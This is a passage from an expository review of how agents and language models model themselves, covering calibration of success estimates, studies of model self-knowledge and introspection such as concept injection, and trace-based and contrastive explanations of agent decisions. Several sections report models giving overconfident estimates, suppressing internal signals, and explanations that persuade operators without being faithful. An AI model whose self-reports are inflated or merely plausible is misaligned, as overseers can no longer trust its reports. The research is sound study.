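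Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods only for these two factors. A program could check the model by testing statistically whether the truck's logs are plausible if the model is right, but a new network has no logs before the first delivery. Alignment with the supervisor's wishes depends partly on whether the rewards rank outcomes as the supervisor would, which is fairly tractable to check. It also depends on whether the model includes everything that matters, and the researchers know of no technique for checking that. Past experience is hard to turn into a formula because it can concern things that the model leaves out. For example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to give up chases early or to wait in ambush, and another company's trucks might encounter this first.

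These gaps are serious because both working scores are calculated as if the model were accurate. A rover whose model greatly overstates its chance of crossing a ripple will simulate one success after another. The only protection is to compare predictions with results. One measure for this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the truck predicts an 80 per cent chance of delivering, it scores 0.04 when it delivers and 0.64 when it doesn't. The Brier score measures the quality of the predictions, not the driving, so a truck that always predicts a zero chance of success and always fails gets a perfect score of 0.

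### Calibrated but uninformative

An agent's estimates are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete 30 per cent of the tasks to which it assigns a 30 per cent chance of success. But a calibrated agent may still be unable to tell which tasks it will fail.

Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks and complete 30:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
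| Estimates | 30% for every task | 60% for 40 tasks, 10% for 60 | 95% for 30 tasks, 85% for 70 |
| Tasks completed | 30 of 100 | 24 of the 40, 6 of the 60 | all of the 30, none of the 70 |
| Average estimate | 30% | 30% | 88% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

To calculate the calibration error, one groups the tasks by estimate, finds the gap between the estimate and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen completed task had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

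Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help predict which tasks it will complete. Agent C's estimates are far too high, but it gives every task it completes a higher estimate than any task it fails.

The difference matters when an agent chooses which tasks to attempt. Suppose a completed task earns $1, a failed one costs $1, and each agent attempts only tasks that it rates above 50 per cent. Agent A attempts nothing and earns nothing. Agent B attempts 40 tasks and earns $8. Agent C attempts all 100 and loses $40. However, if Agent C's operators raise its threshold to 90 per cent, it earns $30, the most possible. Changing the threshold doesn't help Agent A. Operators can correct overconfidence using only a record of past results, but an agent that can't tell its tasks apart needs new information about them.

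### Whether a language model knows an answer

Researchers can ask a language model for its probability of success or train it to produce one, but the model doesn't normally simulate its future attempts as the truck does. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models built by the AI company Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models gave to each lettered answer were well calibrated. Accuracy and calibration both got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

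For open questions, they used two kinds of estimate. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. The model proposes an answer and then judges it, and it judges better if it sees several of its other attempts at the same question. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, estimated from the question alone. To obtain it, they added an extra output to the model and trained that output on questions the model had got right and wrong.

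After training on trivia, P(IK) also helped separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion problems that the model could solve from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated on them. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a document relevant to a trivia question or a useful hint for a math problem, although the training had included neither.

A high P(IK) might reflect only that a question is easy for models in general, rather than anything about the particular model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability that were trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own correct answers than the other model's. So the estimates contain some information about the particular model, but the general difficulty of the questions may account for much of their success.

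### Features for known and unknown names

More direct evidence comes from inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for activations that differ between names a model recognizes and names it doesn't. They studied Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

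The team asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched for features that were active for only one group, and chose those that separated the groups best across all four types. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The feature for unknown names was also more active on songs released after the model's training, as expected if it depends on what the model has learned.

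To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed their strength and asked 100 questions about unknown names. The chat version of Gemma already declined to answer some of them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline nearly all of them, and it also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's influence from the network sharply reduced refusals, which means more false answers, since an answer about an unknown name is likely to be false. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent details, as it did for a made-up player called Wilson Brown, whom the unmodified model had declined to answer about.

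The features affect how the model retrieves facts. Certain parts of the network normally draw information from the name's position in the text. Strengthening the "unknown" feature makes them attend less to that position, even when the model knows the name. The effects on refusals were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

These features come close to an implicit self-model, because they depend on what the model can recall and influence whether it answers. But they respond to names, and a model may recognise a player's name without knowing the player's date of birth. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts errors on particular questions. The best one they found in an earlier Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. They caution that this kind of self-knowledge may be limited to recalling facts.

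### Accepting and declining work

To fix a fault in a program, an agent has to find the cause, edit several files and avoid breaking anything else, so recognising the names in the task isn't enough to predict success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with a simpler case. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, without solving it. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning because otherwise a model might solve the task before giving its estimate.

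Every model overestimated its success rate, although the instructions warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Most models were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable models were not generally better at this. The Claude family was the only one in which stronger models did better, and most Claude models still did worse than several Llama and GPT models.

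Next, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for a correct program or lose $1 for an incorrect one. It could see all earlier contracts and their results. Half of the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and a model that predicted its own success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers ran 512 such series.

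GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures, remaining highly overconfident, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates slightly but accepted far fewer contracts. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious about acting on its estimates, which is the same correction Agent C needed. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at identifying the tasks it would fail. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model brought its average estimate down to the true success rate of 50 per cent.

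Each model nearly always accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above a certain cut-off and declined them when it was below, though the cut-off could change with its profits so far. Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign that the stated estimates guide the decisions. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model had to write its estimate immediately before its decision, in the same reply, and may simply have stayed consistent with that number.

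The choice of tasks also limits what we can learn about self-knowledge from the contracts. The researchers originally drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. A model could therefore do well by judging which tasks are hard in general, without any information about its own particular strengths.

### Estimates before, during and after a task

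Longer tasks give an agent evidence as it works, such as error messages and failed tests. Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models about 500 real software faults to repair, allowing up to 70 tool uses per fault. After each use, the model estimated its chance of success. Most models' estimates did not improve as they worked, which the researchers had not expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first in only four of the ten models. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

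The Sonnet models' estimates first became more informative, then less so. The models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which opened a gap in confidence between these tasks and the rest. Their confidence then slowly rose on the other tasks too, and the gap narrowed.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 harder software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. The second copy could read files but not run code. The researchers asked for estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after it ended, when the second copy could examine the finished changes. In a further test, they told the second copy to search for bugs before giving its final estimate.

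| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

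All three models were far too confident about finished work. Their estimates also separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, when they had much more information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but they point the same way in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. One model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, it estimated a 45 per cent chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name of a setting. After seeing the finished code, it raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the code failed.

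Confidence fell during the work, by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell slightly more on the successes. An operator who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many tasks that were going to succeed. In the earlier experiment, the Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. The two experiments differed in many ways, including the models and the tasks. In the later one, a separate copy of the agent reviewed the work with instructions to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt regardless of the work's quality.

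Telling the model to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, at about twice the cost per task. For example, one task was to make a library website include a new identifier in its search results, and the one-line change written for it failed. A model that reviewed the change in the ordinary way gave it an 85 per cent chance of success. When told to look for bugs, the same model found that a later step would leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25 per cent chance.

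For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the search lowered estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. A simple formula corrected the estimates more accurately. It applies a fixed curve to the model's ordinary final estimates, lowering the numbers but keeping their order. This cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the search for bugs. Because the order stayed the same, the AUROC remained about 0.58. The result is very close to Agent A, with estimates that are almost perfectly calibrated but are higher for a task that will succeed than for one that will fail only 58 per cent of the time. For Claude and Gemini, the search lowered estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests that it found real faults, though these differences too could be due to chance.

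Favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence, because the estimates were too high in every combination of rater and solver. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of another company's model, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

Asking several models for estimates was little help either. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the agent would succeed, counting estimates above 50 per cent as predictions of success. Only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were right. When the models searched the finished work for bugs, they agreed in 44 per cent of cases and were right in 38 per cent of those. The three models could agree because they made the same mistake, as could the candidate body models in the Cornell robot.

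## Whether language models can observe their own internal states

A language model's estimate of its chances of answering correctly contains some information specific to that model, as Kadavath and colleagues found when they compared two models of similar ability. But much of what a model writes about itself could come from its training text, which includes many descriptions of people's thoughts, doubts and moods. The model can therefore write "I hesitated between two answers" whether or not two answers competed inside the network. Asking it further questions doesn't settle whether the report is accurate, because it can produce plausible replies in the same way.

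A model's report counts as introspection only if it draws on the model's internal states by some route other than its visible behaviour. Researchers usually test for this by looking for privileged access. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, favours a definition that Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and two colleagues proposed in 2025. It requires the model to get information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same computing power or less. If a model writes three paragraphs about the sea and then reports that it is thinking about the sea, the report is not evidence of privileged access, because anyone who had read the paragraphs could have guessed the same thing.

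Some experiments compare a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. Others plant a known state in the network and ask the model about it.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers. In a typical question, they gave a model an unfinished sentence and asked for the second character of the continuation it would write. They also asked whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then gave the model the original task in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. They didn't let the model reason in writing before predicting, because they expected basic introspection not to depend on such reasoning.

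Before any special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On types of task absent from the training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. To find out whether the examples alone explained the improvement, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

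| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More data didn't close the gap; in a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

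In a second experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed its behaviour on other prompts too, but included no examples of self-prediction. Where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent.

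Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A network processes text in a fixed series of steps called layers. If a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might produce "Fuji" in one layer and extract the "u" in a later one. This would explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, because the review or story is too long to work out before the first word of the reply.

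Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point to another possible explanation. Two models with similar training tend to behave alike, and every model is more similar to itself than to any other. Llama may predict Llama's behavior better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is a very different model.

To control for this, they compared 21 open models, some of which were almost identical. They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is

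log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence),

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English. If model A has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of model B, even when B is the same model trained from a different random starting point.

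The researchers found no sign that models have special access to their own probabilities. Stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but a model's match with itself was no better than similarity alone would predict. All the correlations were weak, at 0.25 or below. A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no answer is correct and models have more room to differ.

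The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did badly without that training. The tasks also differed, because Binder's models predicted a character in their own answers and Song's reported the probability of a sentence. The remaining disagreement is over why trained models predict their own answers better than other models do. Binder's second experiment partly answers the objection about similarity, because the predictions fitted the new version of GPT-4o better than the old one, even though the two versions are closely related. A stronger test would be to train a model nearly identical to Llama on Llama's answers and check whether Llama still predicted them better.

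More recent models show an advantage without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a benchmark called Introspect-Bench with four tasks:

- predicting a given word of the model's own reply
- predicting which side of an ethical dilemma it will choose after reasoning at length
- working out which of five similar questions produced one of its replies
- guessing a secret word from clues that another copy of itself wrote

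On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, and a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 50 times. But the other models had not been trained on the behaviour they were predicting, so a model's familiarity with its own style could explain the gap. This makes the result weaker evidence than Binder's comparison. The clue task is also of little use for comparing models, because nearly all of them scored above 90 per cent.

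More surprisingly, when GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in a dilemma after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. This could mean that it has access to its later decisions. However, in a smaller model, the researchers found that the request for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, that analysis may explain the better predictions, without the model observing anything about itself.

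### Describing tendencies learned in training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways and then asked them to describe themselves. A model trained to prefer risky gambles described its attitude to lotteries as risk-seeking. Another, trained to write insecure code, stated that its code was insecure. The training examples contained the behaviour but no descriptions of it.

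Song and colleagues suggest that the models' original training text may already have linked such code with descriptions of it as dangerous, so a model that learned to produce the code could describe it that way by association. An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey describes, makes this explanation less likely. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to the features of each option. The models reported these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from what people generally write.

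These experiments are good evidence that models can know facts about themselves that nobody has told them, but weaker evidence that they observe their internal states. Training may store the fact "I care most about price" along with the habit of choosing by price, and the model would then recall the fact without monitoring any decision. One change may also produce both the behaviour and the description. In the gambling case, Wang and colleagues reproduced the self-description by adding a single learned pattern to the model's activations. A pattern that made risk more prominent in everything the model wrote could have both effects. This problem is called causal bypassing, because the experimenter's change causes a correct report without passing through the state that the report describes.

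### Concept injection step by step

To avoid such problems, researchers can take the correct answer directly from the network. In one design, they compute labels from a model's activations and test whether the model can learn to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers trained only on the input words did about as well as the models. In a similar test, about conflicts between a model's memory and its prompt, Gemma 3 27B predicted its own labels with 48 per cent accuracy, while a classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57 per cent. Classifiers could therefore guess the labels from the text, even though the labels were computed from the model's activations.

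Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, instead changed the activations and left the text alone. The method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. The researcher asks the model to "Tell me about bread" and records the activations in one layer just before the reply begins.
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that represents bread.
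3. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that someone may inject a thought into its network. The researcher then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. From just before the question to the end of the reply, a program changes the layer's activations from h to h + αv, where α sets the strength.
5. Another language model grades the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

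The last requirement excludes cases where the model starts writing about bread, notices that this is odd, and infers that someone interfered. In one such reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the injected word "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then corrected itself.

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the thought was injected at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Among the rest, more capable models were not consistently better. Models that had gone through only the first stage of training, which teaches them to predict text, gave many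 false alarms and did no better than chance.

At these rates, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection and the model reports a fifth of them, with no false alarms. Then a "yes" is always right, but a "no" only lowers the chance of an injection from 50 to 44 per cent.

The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones made it ramble about the concept. After an injection of "ocean", it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The results also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies to an injection suggested awareness of it.

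Another experiment tested whether models use internal information when they aren't asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern for bread to the activations before the reply, the model more often claimed that it had meant the word, and invented a reason. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to check its words against an earlier record of what it was about to say, and someone who alters that record can mislead it. The most effective layer for adding the pattern differed from the one in the earlier experiment, which suggests that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

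### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

A model injected with a pattern for bread is likely to write about bread even if it can't observe the pattern. Lindsey therefore finds it unsurprising that the model names the concept correctly, and thinks the result that needs explaining is its initial "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated detection from naming by injecting 821 concepts into the open models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

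At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama gave none in 50. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of replies at any layer. Of 4,733 wrong guesses by Qwen, about three-quarters were "apple", which is also its usual response to "Name a word". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas partial access to the injected concept should have produced guesses related to it.

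The timing of the model's guesses and the results of further interventions also indicate that detection and naming are separate. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the layers tested. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is wrong and then guesses what, and that it reaches the right word only if the injected pattern continues to influence it. They compare this to a well-known account of human introspection, in which people invent explanations for mental processes that they can't observe.

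Lederman and Mahowald also found a problem with the "yes" answers. Lindsey had found that injection doesn't make a model answer yes to unrelated questions. They got the same result with simple questions, but a different one with questions framed like the injection prompt. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Even at one of the more favourable layers, it agreed 29 per cent of the time that it could feel hands. At these favourable layers, it still detected real injections more often than it said yes to the control questions, so a readiness to agree doesn't explain the whole effect. Results from other layers may reflect little more than that readiness.

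### How the detector works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 detects injected concepts. Features in its later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the "no" features. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest "no" features to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The rate at which the model named the concept when told to assume an injection fell much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, which supports the separation between detection and naming.

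The circuit apparently responds to departures from normal in many directions. If some concepts simply pushed the model towards "yes" along a single direction, a pattern and its exact opposite couldn't both trigger detection, but both did for 23.3 per cent of the patterns built from the difference between two easily detected concepts. Some of the early features are specific to a topic, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, so the evidence that feeds the detector depends partly on content.

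The ability appears late in a model's development. Developers have published versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training. The version trained only to predict text and the one then trained to imitate good answers both gave many false alarms. Accurate detection began with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In a follow-up, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate after preference training, but 13.5 points below it after training on the better answers alone. None of this training was about introspection, and pairs on any subject produced the effect to some extent.

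### What the detector can't tell apart

A prompt can also put a model in an unusual state. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. In the original test, where the model could report only an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections but also reported injections in many of the trials without one. When the models could choose between an injection, a manipulation of the text, and neither, Llama was close to chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "neither".

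So these models' reports seem to indicate that something is unusual, not that someone has altered their activations. A rover's slip reading is similar, since either the wheel or the sand can make it high. This interpretation fits Macar's circuit and Lindsey's suggestion of an anomaly detector. It doesn't show that the models lack access to their states, because a prompt about an obsession also changes the activations. A model might correctly detect the change and misjudge its cause.

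Much of the remaining dispute is over what "introspection" should require. For Lederman and Mahowald, detecting an internal anomaly is enough. Singh and colleagues also require a second-order representation, one about another internal state. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be highly accurate and would have privileged access, but it wouldn't represent the altered state as a state of its own. Lindsey, whose definition includes a similar requirement, acknowledges having only indirect evidence that the models meet it. Both kinds of mechanism could give the same answers, so settling this question will take more than measuring accuracy. It will take more work like Macar's on what happens inside the network.

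### Information that a model holds but doesn't report

A model may fail to report a state even when its network contains the information. In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tested this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the activations for one of them, and asked the model which one they had altered. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it answers. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

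| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, an external probe could identify the altered sentence almost perfectly, while the model's own answers were no better than guesses. Even before training, when the network's weights were still random, the probe's accuracy was 37.2 per cent. A large change to one sentence leaves traces that the network's structure carries forward to later words, so the model only has to learn to use an obvious signal to answer correctly. The change was also very strong, at four times the usual size of the activations. When the researchers made it in a slightly later layer, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7 per cent.

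This base model could locate a change without any preference training, whereas Lindsey and Macar found that base models couldn't reliably detect one. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model that answers "yes" too readily will give false alarms in a detection test, but this habit doesn't lower its score in Rubin's test, where every trial contains a change.

Other evidence suggests that finished models also suppress what they detect. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection* (2026), found that signs of an injection emerge in the middle layers and weaken before the model answers. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern when models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the injection often raised the odds of "yes" over "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

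Low detection rates may be partly due to training that teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations that leads Gemma to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Success rates from ordinary conversation may therefore underestimate what a model can detect. They also depend on how developers have trained the model to talk about itself, so they are a poor basis for comparing models.

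### Training models to introspect

If models hold information that they don't report, training might lead them to report it. Macar and colleagues trained a fixed pattern on 400 concepts, with and without injections, and added it to Gemma's activations at all times. On 100 new concepts, the pattern raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 54.7 points, without false alarms. The researchers think the pattern mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects.

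Rivera and Africa also adjusted the network itself. The best resulting model detected 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts, again with no false alarms and for concepts outside the training set. But the training also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, so a developer would have to weigh better self-reports against worse safety behaviour.

These gains carry over to new concepts, but the task stays the same. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may give a model a mechanism for passing one test without revealing or creating a general ability. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues, who found that a trained model's accurate reports about an internal signal can depend on other information that merely tends to accompany it. Directly changing the signal during training reduced this dependence.

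Binder and colleagues tested whether training models to predict properties of short answers had wider benefits, and found few. On a separate collection of self-knowledge tests, the models improved consistently only on the test most similar to their training. They were also not clearly better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

The researchers also trained models to predict whether a model will abandon its answer when someone asks "Are you sure?", a tendency that matters more to users. Llama 70B predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 76.5 per cent accuracy, so Llama's access to its own network gave it no advantage.

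## How self-models are used to explain decisions

Before a machine acts, operators can use a prediction of what it will do. After it does something surprising, they usually want to know why. The answer may be a record of how the machine made the decision, a reconstruction of that process, or a justification for the action.

When a rescue robot breaks off its search of a building and drives back to base, its log might show that the battery reading fell below 20 per cent, that this met the condition of its plan for returning, and that it then selected that plan. Such a log records the steps that produced the decision. If the robot keeps no log, an engineer can work out afterwards which beliefs and goals would account for the return. A reconstruction that attributes the return to a low battery would be wrong if the robot turned back because it had lost its radio link. The robot could also display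 the message "Returning now protects the mission". That is a justification, meant to get the operator to accept the decision, and it may succeed even if the mission's safety played no part in the decision.

A self-model can supply a record of a decision if the agent stores its beliefs, goals and choices while it decides. Otherwise, it offers only material for reconstructing the decision, such as a list of the agent's plans. A justification doesn't need a self-model. Researchers who study language models call an explanation plausible if it sounds right and faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that more capable models may give more plausible explanations without giving more faithful ones.

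### Answering from a trace

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, wrote a program that answers users' questions from a record. It works with agents written in Gwendolen, the BDI language that Stringer and colleagues also use. One of the tutorial examples is a robot that has to pick up rubble. Suppose its plan is: "if the goal is to be holding rubble, and I believe that I am at square (5,5) and that there is rubble here, lift the rubble." While the robot runs, the program adds each important event to a trace:

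1. The agent starts with the goal of holding rubble.
2. The sensors report that the robot is at square (5,5) and that there is rubble there, and the agent adds both beliefs.
3. The agent looks for plans that match its goal and finds that this plan's condition is true.
4. It selects the plan.
5. The robot lifts the rubble.

If a user asks why the robot lifted the rubble, the program searches backwards through the trace for the last time the robot selected a plan containing that action. It then finds the goal that triggered the plan and the check that found the plan's condition true. The user learns that the robot selected a plan that includes lifting because it had the goal of holding rubble and believed that it was at square (5,5) with rubble there. The answer ends there by default, but the user can click on a belief to find out where it came from, which in this case is the sensors. For the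 goal, the program would report that the robot had it from the start.

BDI agents often work on several goals at once, so the robot might reply to a radio message between selecting the plan and lifting the rubble. The program therefore numbers each intention and follows only the events that belong to the relevant one. The trace mainly stores changes, because saving the complete state at every step would slow the agent down. A dictionary written for each application translates formulas such as at(5,5) into ordinary sentences.

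Koeman and colleagues also tried the program on an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing its route based on the wind and the acceptable risk. The agent's developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but the researchers had not yet tested them with any. Their prototype can't explain why an agent did not do something.

### Why this action and not another

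Someone who asks why a robot lifted rubble may want to know why it didn't call for help instead. Such a question is contrastive because it compares the action with an alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how to compute an answer.

In the paper's example, an agent wants coffee and has three options. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen, using its own staff card or a colleague's. It can get decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or it can buy good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent gets its own card and goes to the kitchen. Ann is out, but a colleague's card is available and the agent has money for the shop. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

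- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- The agent preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" is only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

To shorten the answer, the program arranges the agent's goals and plans as a tree and finds the point where the paths to the two actions separate. Here, that point is the choice of card. The wish for kitchen coffee and Ann's absence are higher up the tree and apply equally to both actions, so the program leaves them out and keeps the conditions and preferences that determined the choice of card. It also omits whatever made earlier actions possible, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those actions if they had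 been surprising. If the question names no alternative, the program computes an answer for every action the agent could have taken instead and combines the results.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and every possible alternative. Beyond 10 parts, longer full answers did not come with longer contrastive answers, whose median length stayed roughly the same.

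### What people thought of the explanations

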